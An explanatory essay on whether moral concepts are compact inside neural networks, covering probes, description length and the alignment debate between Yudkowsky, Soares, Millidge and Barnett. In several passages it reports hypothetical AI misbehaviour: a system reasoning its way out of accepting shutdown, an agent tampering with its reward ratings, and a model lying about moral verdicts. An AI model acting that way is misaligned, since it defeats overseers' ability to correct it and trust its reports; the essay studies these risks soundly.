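# Are ethical concepts simple features inside neural networks?

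## What does it mean for a concept to be simple inside a neural network?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. An old argument in the field is that machines will learn skills more easily than values because human values are complicated. For decades nobody could test this, because no machine had learned anything resembling a moral concept. Large neural networks can now discuss moral cases in ordinary language, and researchers can look inside them for the concepts involved. Some of these concepts are easy to find. For example, a list of about two thousand numbers, applied to a network's internal activity, can separate sentences about harm from neutral ones.

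Whether ethical concepts are simple depends on what "simple" means. A network could have a compact concept of harm that is wrong, or an accurate one that doesn't affect its behavior, so compactness is separate from both accuracy and influence on behavior. Compactness can also be measured in several ways, which can give opposite answers about the same concept.

### Networks, activations and directions

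A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each word or piece that could come next. Chatbots are language models with further training.

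The computation runs through a stack of layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer below and produces new ones. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is called an activation, and its length is the layer's width. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 1.5 billion parameters and 16 layers of width 2,048, so it turns each piece of text into 16 lists of 2,048 numbers, one per layer.

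An activation of 2,048 numbers marks a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. To find how far an activation extends along a direction, we multiply their matching entries and add the products. In three dimensions, the activation (2, 0, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) give 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. If the total is high for texts about harm and low for other texts, the direction can represent harm. A linear probe adds a constant to this total and classifies a text as being about harm when the result is above zero. Researchers fit the constant and the direction's entries, called weights, to labelled examples without changing the network itself.

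Training has two phases, pretraining and then fine-tuning. In pretraining, the parameters start as random numbers. The network predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of general text, and nobody labels the passages that describe wrongdoing. In fine-tuning, which is much shorter, developers train the network on examples of the conduct they want, or reinforce outputs that are scored highly by people or by a model trained to imitate people's ratings. What a network has learned about how the world works, including people, is called its world model. Most of it comes from pretraining, while fine-tuning mainly shapes the network's conduct.

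A network that has a moral concept before fine-tuning must have learned it by predicting text. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for such concepts in OLMo-2 1B at successive stages of pretraining. It used six probes, one for each category of moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The probes were right 51 percent of the time when the network's parameters were random, which is chance. They reached 73 percent after 1,000 steps of training and 97 percent after 5,000, so they detect something the network learned during pretraining.

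### Four measures of simplicity

Let V be a concept or a whole set of values, and let W be a world model. V has to be something definite, such as a rule that takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict.

The absolute description length of V, written K(V) and usually called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces V with no input. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with a string of ten thousand ones, which has low complexity because a short program can print "1" ten thousand times. The digits of pi look random, but a short program can produce them too. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. For a moral concept, K(V) includes everything a computer with no prior knowledge would need to apply it, such as what a person is, what pain is, and what counts as a promise.

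Conditional complexity, K(V given W), is the length of the shortest program that produces V when given W as input. If W already describes persons and pain, the program only has to single out V. How much W shortens the program depends on what it contains, and a world model of planetary orbits would barely shorten it.

Another measure is how many labelled examples a learner needs to apply the concept to new cases with few errors. This number depends on the learner as well as the concept, since a learner that already has a good world model has less left to learn.

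The last is the number of directions needed to read the concept from a network's activations. If a single linear probe can read the concept, that number is one.

A concept can easily be simple by one of these measures and not by another. A one-line program can check whether a text has an even number of letters, so the absolute complexity of that rule is tiny, yet a network that never needed the rule may have no direction for it. Harm may instead require a long description from scratch but only a single direction inside a trained network. Even a single direction can take many bits to specify, because in a wide layer it is a list of thousands of numbers.

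Absolute and conditional complexity do constrain each other. Inequalities in *Algorithmic Information Theory: a brief non-technical guide to the field* imply that, apart from small constants,

K(V given W) ≤ K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V given W).

Having the world model as an input never makes the shortest description of V longer by more than a constant. One way to describe V from scratch is to describe the world model first and then pick V out of it, so the shortest description from scratch can be longer than the one given the world model by up to roughly the length of the world model's own description. People who call human values complicated and people who call them simple can both be right if the first group means the description from scratch and the second means the description given the world model.

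### A probe and the network it reads

In the OLMo-2 example, a linear probe on a layer of width 2,048 has one weight per entry plus a constant, or 2,049 numbers in total. At 16 bits each, they take up about 4 kilobytes. The network has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up about 3 gigabytes at the same precision, some 730,000 times as much. For a reader who already has the network, 4 kilobytes are enough to specify the concept of care, or at least whatever the probe for care responds to. A reader without the network would need both the network and the probe, because no other description of the same thing is available.

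Three gigabytes is an upper limit on the absolute complexity, and surely much too high, since most of the network has nothing to do with care. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, which asks whether AI systems might behave well in training as a means to other goals, Joe Carlsmith tried a closer estimate for a larger model. He assumed that a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1 percent of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts, which leaves at most about a million parameters for honesty. But this division treats each concept as separate, and honesty depends on others such as belief, speech and intention. A million parameters may be a fair cap on what honesty adds to a network that already has those concepts, but it is too low as a cap on the absolute complexity of honesty if the supporting concepts require many parameters.

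### From bits to examples

Description length has a classical link to the number of examples. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* traces the theorem to 1987, and Karlin (2017), in *CSE 522*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof. Suppose a rule is wrong on a fraction e or more of all cases. The chance that it nevertheless labels m independent examples correctly is at most (1 − e) to the power m, which is less than exp(−em). There are about 2^k rules with descriptions of k bits. The chance that any bad one among them survives all the examples is therefore at most 2^k × exp(−em). Requiring this to be no more than d, the acceptable chance of failure, and solving for m gives

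m = (k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / e.

With this many examples, any k-bit rule that fits all of them will, with probability at least 1 − d, be wrong on less than a fraction e of new cases. The new cases must come from the same source as the examples, and the code for writing down rules must be fixed before anyone sees the data. For an error of 5 percent (e = 0.05) and a 1 percent chance of failure (d = 0.01), the formula gives these values:

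| What the learner has to settle | Bits (k) | Examples that suffice (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: a single rule, fixed in advance | 0 | 93 |
| One concept out of 2^50 | 50 | 786 |
| A probe of width 2,048, at one bit per number | 2,049 | about 28,500 |
| The same probe, at 16 bits per number | 32,784 | about 455,000 |
| All parameters of OLMo-2 1B, at 16 bits each | 24 billion | about 333 billion |

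The 50 bits come from a thought experiment by Carlsmith. If a network has 2^50 concepts (about a million billion), a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. A learner that only had to find the right label could do so with fewer than 800 examples, no matter how complex the concept is.

*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) explains why a concept's intricacy doesn't affect the guarantee. The proof relies only on the fact that there are few short descriptions. The note's example is a list of classification rules chosen by an arbitrary numerical recipe, nearly all of which would be extremely long if written as programs. Because the list is short, a rule from it that fits the data has the same guarantee. So k measures the length of the list of candidates, and a world model can shorten that list a great deal without making any concept on it simpler.

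### Why stored bits overstate complexity

Real probes need far fewer than 455,000 examples. Reblitz-Richardson fitted each of the six probes to 64 sentences, 32 about a moral foundation and 32 matched neutral ones, and every probe reached 100 percent accuracy at its best layer. The test sets were small, with at most 16 sentences per foundation, and a perfect score on 16 is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 percent. At a 20 percent error rate and the same 1 percent chance of failure, 64 examples are enough for a rule of 11 bits, far fewer than the 32,784 bits in the probe's file.

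Part of the explanation is that the formula states how many examples suffice in the worst case, and a learner often needs fewer. But the file size is also a poor measure of how much the learner has to work out. Some of the file stores unnecessary precision, because a probe's answer depends only on whether the weighted sum is above zero, and small changes to the weights rarely alter that. Yet even at one bit per number the formula gives 28,500 examples, so excess precision cannot be the full explanation.

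The rest has to do with how many different probes would work. If activations for moral and neutral sentences lie well apart, many directions separate them, and it hardly matters which one training finds. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a long random list of candidate probes. If one candidate in two thousand works, the sender can give the position of the first good one in about 11 bits, although each probe on the list takes up 4 kilobytes. Reblitz-Richardson's stability checks are consistent with this, since the data determined the probes' verdicts rather well but their directions only loosely. Refitting the probes on resampled sentence pairs moved the directions in the early layers by roughly 40 degrees on average, while the original probes in those layers scored 87.5 percent or better.

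Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned the idea into a measurement. Their sender knows the correct labels for a set of activations, and the receiver has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, including any bits used to describe the probe. One of their codes transmits the probe's weights, but uses few bits for any weight whose exact value makes little difference. Their other code never transmits the weights. Instead, the sender transmits a small batch of labels, both sides train the same probe on it, and the probe's predictions reduce the number of bits needed for the next batch. This repeats until all the labels are sent. The code is short when the probe learns from few examples.

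Voita and Titov tried both codes on ELMo, an early language model, with a probe that had to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. A single layer of the probe has a million weights, or 16 million bits at 16 bits each, but the best total for probe and labels together was 85,000 bits. For comparison, they also gave every word a random tag, a task with no pattern beyond the list of words itself. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on real grammar (93.7 percent), so accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo represented the random tags better. But the description length was 267,000 bits for the random tags and 163,000 for grammar. The two codes agreed closely throughout, so Voita and Titov conclude that learning from little data and needing only a small probe both reflect the strength of the regularity in the activations.

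More recent theory extends this from probes to whole networks. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that, for models that fit their training data almost perfectly, the number of extra bits needed for batch-by-batch coding is an upper limit on the description length of the trained parameters. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points to generalization guarantees that can become tighter as a network gains parameters, because larger networks can end up more compressible. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how complicated a learned function is.

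### The choice of language, and what stands in for the ideal measure

Kolmogorov complexity has two defects as a practical measure. It depends on the programming language, and no program can compute it.

A program in one general-purpose language will run in another if a translator comes with it, so switching languages changes K by at most the length of the translator, whatever the object. This constant hardly matters for very long strings but matters a great deal for short ones, and *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) notes that it can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol prints a complete account of human values, and K(V) in that language would be a bit or two. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore regard a statement that some object has a complexity of exactly so many bits as "not very meaningful".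 Carlsmith raises the same worry about arguments over which goals are simplest for a network, where the differences may be a few dozen bits and the constant could easily be larger. Conditional complexity does not remove the problem, but it makes the most important choice explicit, because a trained network acts rather like a language with many concepts built in, and W records which network it is.

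No program can compute K. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) bases the proof on an old paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in nineteen. If a program could compute K, a slightly longer program could search for the first number whose complexity is at least a million bits and print it. The search program needs only some fixed code and the figure "one million", which takes about 40 bits to write in a suitable encoding. It would therefore describe the number in fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the number's complexity.

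Researchers therefore work with codes they can run. A compression program such as gzip gives an upper limit on the complexity of a file. The stored size of a trained network is an upper limit on the complexity of the function it computes, and the codes of Voita and Titov give such a limit for labels given activations. Carlsmith counts parameters instead, which avoids choosing a programming language and ties the measure to a resource that training has to allocate. Compression gives only upper limits. A small probe that works shows that a concept has a short description given the network, but a long description of human values is much weaker evidence that they are complex, because a shorter one may exist.

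## Why were values expected to be harder to learn than capabilities?

The best-known argument that values are harder to learn than capabilities comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It has four premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true. First, human values can't be described briefly. Second, a system that gets them slightly wrong loses most of what matters. Third, experience corrects a system's false beliefs but not its wrong values. Fourth, many unwanted goals fit the training data as well as the intended goal does, but few incompetent ways of acting fit it.

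### Human values have a long description

In *Complexity of value*, a wiki article last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who must write down an AI system's goals completely, so that the system never has to consult people again. He argues that the goals would need to contain a large amount of information for the system to act acceptably, which is a claim about absolute description length, K(V).

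Yudkowsky starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom and adventure. He argues that these don't reduce to one another. A system that maximized only happiness might give people more freedom if it could make only small changes, since freedom makes people a little happier. A more powerful system could get more happiness by filling the universe with brains set to maximum happiness, and would then have no reason to provide freedom. Each word on the list also leaves out a lot of detail. To explain "worthwhile happiness", programmers would have to rule out a brain with a wire in its pleasure center, then a person living among simulated friends, and so on. Each correction adds a preference that the earlier ones did not imply.

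Yudkowsky adds a counting argument. Most 1,000-byte strings can't be described much more briefly, so he expects attempts to reduce all values to one simple principle to fail, as he thinks Jeremy Bentham's reduction to pleasure did. He says fewer than 1 in 1,024 of these strings compress to 990 bytes, though the true share is far smaller, below 1 in 2^79. But the count applies to strings picked at random, and human values came from evolution and culture. They could have a short description that is hard to see, as the digits of pi do.

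Yudkowsky allows that a very short program might produce human values by re-running evolutionary history until something like humanity appeared. The Kolmogorov complexity of human values, K(V), could then be small, since this measure ignores running time. He sets such programs aside because they would need unrealistic computing power and would create and discard billions of intelligent species. His thesis is therefore about the shortest description that developers could find and use. It also excludes what he calls "meta" solutions, such as an instruction to find out what people want, which can be short because it leaves most of the information in people's heads.

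A short specification that a powerful system could pursue with good results would refute this premise, but a single direction for harm in a trained network would not, because the direction is useless without the rest of the network.

### A near miss loses most of what matters

Yudkowsky thinks a nearly correct description of values wouldn't give nearly correct results, which makes a long description more of a problem. If an exact definition of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, a system with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95 percent. The missing 50 bytes could be the requirement that somebody is conscious to enjoy the happiness.

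His essay *Value is Fragile* uses boredom to make the same point. It describes a mind that has almost every human value but no wish for variety, and so spends the rest of time replaying a single, highly optimized experience.

A hypothetical example shows how one omission can do so much damage. Suppose there are 1,000 possible experiences, worth between 90 and 100 points each and 95 on average, and the future has room for 1,000. Suppose also that people value an experience only the first time it occurs. The best future then contains each experience once and is worth 95,000 points. A mind that shares all of these ratings but doesn't mind repetition will pick the top experience 1,000 times. It scores that future at 100,000 points, about 5 percent more than the varied one, while people would score it at 100 points, about 99.9 percent less. Yet people and the mind agree on every comparison between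 two single experiences, so no number of such comparisons would reveal the difference.

Any intelligent system has a reason to try new things, since it might otherwise miss better options. But Yudkowsky argues that most goal-directed systems would explore only as long as exploring helped them, and then repeat the best option they had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake. What counts as novelty is also complicated. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* summarizes an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky observes that people don't want to tire of breathing but do want to tire of replaying one level of a video game, and that changing the shade of its pixels doesn't make it a new game. The invented example leaves out this difficulty, because it assumes that somebody has already decided which experiences are the same.

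In the example, the mind also controls the whole future. If it controlled only ten of the 1,000 places and people filled the rest, the loss would be less than 1 percent. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a thread of comments on the essay, one reader agrees that relentless pursuit of an imprecise goal probably leads to a dull universe, but adds that one system would first have to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage over everything else.

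Fragility is distinct from simplicity, but it affects how many examples a learner needs because it determines how much error is tolerable. By the formula in the previous section, a rule of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, needs at most about 111,000 examples to get its error below 5 percent with a 1 percent chance of failure, which is a modest number for machine learning. But the guarantee applies only to new cases from the same source as the examples. A system that maximizes a score selects cases with unusually high scores, and these are likely to include the ones its rule overrates.

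If a system pursued a slightly wrong version of human values very hard and still produced something people endorsed, that would be evidence against the premise that human values are fragile. People often live well under institutions designed by others whose values differ from theirs. This is rather weak evidence against a strict version of the premise, since no person or institution has ever had the power to optimize the whole future.

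### Experience corrects beliefs but not values

Yudkowsky argues that good reasoning about facts has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and match the evidence. So human brains, which natural selection shaped on problems such as finding fruit and avoiding snakes, could later work out general relativity. He sees no comparable core in ethics, so a system that learns to act well on several kinds of moral problem may fail on a very different kind. His view rests on what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that a system of any intelligence can have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

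Soares makes a similar argument about training in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately, so training pulls it towards general competence. The goal that this competence serves is a "free parameter", and nothing pulls it as strongly towards what the developers want. For example, a system with false beliefs about steel will build bridges that collapse, and it can learn from the collapse. But a paperclip maximizer that makes a lot of paperclips never runs into a failure that would teach it to want something else.

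The relevant measure of difficulty is again the number of labelled examples needed. A system can check its factual predictions against what happens, without human labels, but people have to supply the labels for what it should pursue. The length of the goal's description hardly matters. The goals of making as many diamonds as possible and as few as possible differ by about one bit, but a system could not learn from any physics experiment which to adopt.

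But what people value is also a fact about the world. When a language model mispredicts someone's moral verdict, pretraining corrects the error like any other. The premise can therefore apply only to what a system pursues, not to what it knows. Beren Millidge and Matthew Barnett use this distinction in their replies to the old argument. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of Soares's claim, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. The premise would be doubtful if systems' goals moved closer to human ones as the systems became more capable, without any additional human feedback about goals.

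### Many goals fit the same training data

Soares imagines a company that trains an AI system in games and simulations. The system follows objectives stated in English, lets its operators shut it down, and answers moral questions correctly. Then it becomes capable in areas far from its training, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He predicts that its skills will carry over to these areas but its good behavior will not. For example, the system may have accepted shutdown in games, but it can now work out that being shut down would stop it from achieving its goals.

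His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored hunger and sexual desire because they led people to have descendants in ancestral conditions. When humans later understood reproduction, they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. A desire for sex and a desire for descendants had led to similar behavior until the environment changed. Incompetence rarely stays hidden like this, because a system that plans badly fails at its training tasks.

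Yudkowsky describes the same problem in terms of information. If the training data never depend on 50 of the 1,000 bytes in a definition, then 2^400 different definitions fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind will not show which one is right. So this premise is also about the number of labelled examples, but here the formula gives no guarantee because the new cases differ in kind from the old ones. Conditional complexity also matters if a learner tends to choose the candidate that is shortest given the concepts it already has. A 2026 restatement of the argument starts from this kind of bias towards simple functions.

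Two commenters on Soares's post point out weaknesses in the evolutionary analogy. One notes that evolution selected behavior directly, whereas an AI system can learn a world model and a reward function separately and use both to plan. This commenter expects the separation to help alignment generalize, though not nearly enough to solve the problem. The other notes that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between AI training and evolution, so the analogy alone can't show which methods will fail.

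If language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, Soares considers this "not much evidence either way", because he expects such successes before the turn anyway. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could systems passing certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he can't say which thresholds. He concedes that sceptics may therefore stay sceptical until it is too late.

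The premise is easier to test than his forecast. Researchers can train a model on data that fit two goals equally well and then test it where the goals conflict. If the model's behavior usually matched the intended goal, even in situations very unlike the training data, this would count against the premise.

None of this depends on human values being complicated. Soares thinks it is hard to give a capable AI system even the goal in Yudkowsky's test problem, which is to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. So evidence that trained networks represent moral concepts compactly bears on how much information it takes to specify a value, but it doesn't answer his claim that training fails to settle which goal a system pursues.

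### Do moral concepts have a pattern to learn?

All four premises assume that there is something definite to learn, but some philosophers doubt that moral concepts follow any pattern that principles could capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that moral particularists deny that morality is best understood through principles. They point out that the same fact can count in favor of an action in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but sometimes it is a reason not to, or no reason at all.

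Particularists have often gone further and called morality "shapeless". *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) defines this as the view that the actions a moral word correctly applies to share no non-moral property. On this view, no description in terms of pain, promises or deaths would pick out exactly the wrong actions.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Their example is an action that looks wrong because it breaks a promise, then right because breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again because many more people died as a result. As Tsu reconstructs their argument, people have finite minds and learn a concept from finitely many cases, yet they can apply it to new ones, and the best explanation is that the cases share a pattern that people have picked up. The pattern may be enormously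 complex, or take the form "A or B or C", and people may be unable to state it.

Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, replies with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes. People recognize robins as birds faster than they recognize penguins as birds, which suggests that they learn the features of typical birds rather than something all birds share. But this doesn't rule out a pattern. "Similar enough to a typical case" is a finite rule, and the cases that satisfy it have that similarity in common even if they share no other single feature. A linear probe applies much the same kind of rule.

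John McDowell (1979) wrote in *Virtue and Reason* that one knows what to do "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person". In later work, which Tsu discusses, McDowell argues that the pattern behind an ethical concept may lie in people's shared responses rather than in the actions. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man in colorful costume who dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not see why they count as filial piety.

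McDowell and his opponents could both be right, because the length of a description depends on what its reader already knows. A description of moral concepts in terms of non-moral facts alone might be hopelessly long, while a description for a reader who already had a detailed model of human responses might be short. A network that learned moral concepts from human text would fit both views. It would show that a finite learner can pick up a pattern nobody can state, an ability that Tsu says Jackson, Pettit and Smith fail to explain, but much of that pattern could consist of facts about people.

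Tsu also objects that applying a word consistently doesn't guarantee that the things it applies to are alike. He uses the example of "grue", a word invented by philosophers for things examined up to today that look green and things examined later that look blue. Someone who had learned "grue" and someone who had learned "green" would have agreed about every emerald so far, so no one could tell from their past answers which word each had learned. But they would disagree about emeralds first examined tomorrow.

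## Do values come almost free with a model of the world?

People write constantly about what they value, so a model that predicts their writing well has to predict praise, blame, advice and apologies. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in May 2024 that language models therefore learn human values during pretraining with almost no extra effort. He expects alignment to generalize further than capabilities, the opposite of Soares's prediction. He started from a conjecture in a paper on training with human feedback that models that score outputs usually generalize better than models that produce them. Millidge gave five reasons for his view. Some concern how many bits a value takes up, and others concern how much computing it takes to apply one.

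### Is judging easier than acting?

Fine-tuning on human ratings often uses a reward model, a model trained to imitate those ratings. Millidge points out that the part that produces the score is often a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of a large language model. A linear layer that outputs one score is no bigger than a linear probe.

But that layer's input is the activations of a full-sized network, so its size is evidence only of low conditional complexity. Even the conditional figure may be too low, because developers usually adjust the rest of the reward model's weights too. The same reasoning would wrongly suggest that predicting text is easy. The last layer of a language model has a separate list of weights for each possible next piece of text, so it computes the score for the word "the" from a single direction.

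Millidge also argues that a system can judge outcomes without being certain about them. It can treat an outcome as bad when it is unsure, and will usually do fine, but assuming the worst doesn't help a system work out how to build a bridge. Suppose a system rates plan A at 80, give or take 2, and plan B at 95, give or take 20. If it subtracts twice the margin of error, A scores 76 and B scores 55, so it picks A, the safer plan. If it wrongly puts B's margin at 2, B scores 91 and it picks B. This kind of caution protects against errors only when the margins allow for them, so it wouldn't help the mind that lacks any wish for variety, which assigns no uncertainty to its ratings.

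Language models do show some appropriate doubt. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) found that most models give the common-sense answer to clear questions, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and are uncertain about ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. However, a few large proprietary models clearly preferred the same answers even in the ambiguous cases. Caution also has drawbacks when every option, including doing nothing, might be harmful.

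Another reason comes from computer science. A computer can check any proof written in a formal language step by step, but no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof exists. Millidge thinks outcomes are similar, in that it is much easier to see that a situation would be good than to bring it about. That is often true, but a proof checker has an exact standard, the rules of logic, and the proof contains everything it needs. Someone who judges a plan first has to foresee its effects. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a critique of an optimistic essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, notes that this takes intelligence as well as knowledge of what people would say. The system was also supposed to learn the standard itself. A mind that doesn't mind repetition can check a repetitive future against its ratings very quickly and still get the wrong answer.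 Checking may take less computing time than finding, but none of the four measures of simplicity includes computing time, and the difference doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to get the standard right.

Millidge's other two reasons come from observing people. He thinks most human problems arise because people don't know what they want or can't achieve it, and that few arise because people mistake bad outcomes for good ones. This argument is partly circular, since human judgement is the usual standard for a good outcome. The claim also looks less true when later generations judge by a different standard, since many slaveholders thought slavery was acceptable.

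He adds that small children know what they want, even in situations new to them, long before they can get it. This shows that a mind can have clear preferences before it has skills, but it is weak evidence that values are easy to learn, because nobody teaches a baby to want milk. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* gives the example of an alien child who instinctively likes sorting pebbles. The child could learn a human language through rewards without losing interest in pebbles.

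Millidge doesn't think any of this solves alignment. Someone still has to decide which values to instill, and a model trained hard against a reward model may learn to produce outputs that the reward model overrates. Still, his reasons make it likely that a capable language model will contain a lot of information about human values.

### Asking GPT-4 what is good

Few people expected this information to become available so soon. A researcher on AI ethics recalls in the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that until about mid-2022 the idea of an AI system with any competence about norms was "fanciful". OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that year, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 came close to giving developers a human value function, which takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is.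 GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Anyone could ask it to judge an outcome and use the answer in another program.

The blogger dynomight tried a version of this with several models. In one question, a woman considers killing her grandmother, painlessly and in secret, to give the money away, and the models had to estimate what percentage of Western adults would approve. The models' estimates compared well with the average guess of the blog's readers, but dynomight cautioned that these were all ordinary puzzles.

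GPT-4 rarely misread instructions in ways people didn't intend, and Barnett thought this counted against an older expectation that AI would. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky had described a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building, which a genie could grant by flinging her out. To be safe, the wish would have to include every judgement the wisher would make about the result. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

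In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had not expected, at any time since 1996, that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said he had stressed complexity because developers have to get all of a complicated target into a system's preferences, which is harder and more dangerous than getting in a single bit. He compared good predictions of human approval to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine but don't solve the main problem.

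Barnett's argument was about specifying human values, which is different from understanding them or caring about them. He had not claimed that anyone expected AI systems to lack understanding. A system understands human values if it has the information needed to predict people's verdicts. Developers have specified those values if they have a function that returns the verdicts when they ask. An uncooperative system might understand the values but refuse to report the verdicts or lie about them. A system cares about the values if its own decisions depend on them.

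The written record gives each side some support. A wiki page that Barnett attributes to Yudkowsky described a function from physical descriptions of the universe to their true value, and suggested that such a function would probably solve "the whole problem" for a superintelligence, which suggests that specifying values was a central difficulty. But Soares had already warned, in the abstract of a paper on value learning, that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. According to a later review of Barnett's post, people in this community did change their minds, since in 2007 they thought nobody could safely extract approximate human values into a convenient form, and by 2023 a language model had done so. A year after his post, Barnett regretted his careless wording but stood by the claim that fears of rigidly literal AI fit current language models badly.

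How much the achievement helps is a separate question. The instruction "ask GPT-4 what is good" takes very few bits. One critic objected that "dial a random number and ask whoever picks up" also takes few bits, and no one thinks that solves alignment. A defender replied that a person on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model can be part of the system it guides and share that system's concepts. Both instructions are short because they point to something large, a trained network or a human being.

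*Constitutional AI Alignment* gives a more recent version of the same idea, in which a short verbal pointer picks out a large and complex object that the model learned from human text. Its example, the instruction "Be as harmless and ethical as possible", has 38 characters, or about 300 bits, while even a small language model takes up some 3 gigabytes. But a short pointer can still pick out something inaccurate, and a better world model also shortens the pointers to unwanted goals.

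GPT-4 rates descriptions, so it may also approve a plan whose description leaves out a harmful side effect. An agent trained on GPT-4's ratings could learn to pursue good outcomes, outcomes that GPT-4 would rate highly, or high ratings obtained by any means, including tampering. These goals earn the same reward as long as the ratings are right and the agent has no chance to tamper with them, so the training wouldn't determine which one the agent learns.

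Barnett accepts that this problem remains open, and that a specification as good as an ordinary person's could fail under extreme optimization. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he allows that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it. He finds it more plausible that its good behavior generalizes in the natural way, partly because evaluation is usually easier than generation. GPT-4's behavior is some evidence for this, though models can describe a norm correctly and still break it.

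### Ordinary judgements and idealized ones

Part of the dispute came from different meanings of "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant the judgements people give when asked, which GPT-4 can supply. Yudkowsky often means what he calls coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Idealized judgements of this kind would require new moral arguments and concepts, and the commenter who drew this distinction thought finding them would be about as hard as inventing new science. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that no training data could fully mark out a category such as "good", because people haven't yet imagined most of the borderline cases the future could contain.

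Measures of simplicity give very different results for ordinary human judgements and idealized values. Human text gives a model many examples of ordinary judgements to learn from. Idealized values may have a short definition for a reader who already knows about people, such as "what they would conclude after ideal reflection". But nobody has done that reflection, so nobody can label examples of its conclusions.

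Soares proposed a partial test in which developers would train a model only on text written up to 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect upcoming models to come up with anything like extrapolated volition on their own, though he added that the test measures the relevant ability only indirectly.

Barnett considers this standard too high. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky says his warnings are about whether developers can build an AI that doesn't kill nearly everyone, not about perfect alignment or difficult moral dilemmas. For building such an AI, ordinary judgements about clear cases would help a lot, and GPT-4 already makes them fairly well.

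But Yudkowsky wouldn't use a model's understanding of how people talk about morality to direct a superintelligence. He would rather instill traits such as corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction) and a preference for having little impact on the world. In a comment on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he says that these aren't in the training data because humans don't have such values. Another commenter objects that people do discuss them, so a language model can learn the concepts. If that is right, a model can learn about a value that few people hold without adopting it.

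### What evolution could have written down

The size of the human genome suggests an upper limit on the complexity of the inherited part of human values. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. People carry two nearly identical copies, so the second adds little information. Everything the genome specifies about what people want must fit in this space, along with the instructions for building organs such as the heart and liver.

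Yudkowsky traces human values to evolution, so his own account implies such a limit. A network of about 390 million 16-bit parameters takes up as much space as the genome, and OLMo-2 1B takes up about four times as much. Lack of room is therefore no reason to expect a language model to miss the innate part of human values.

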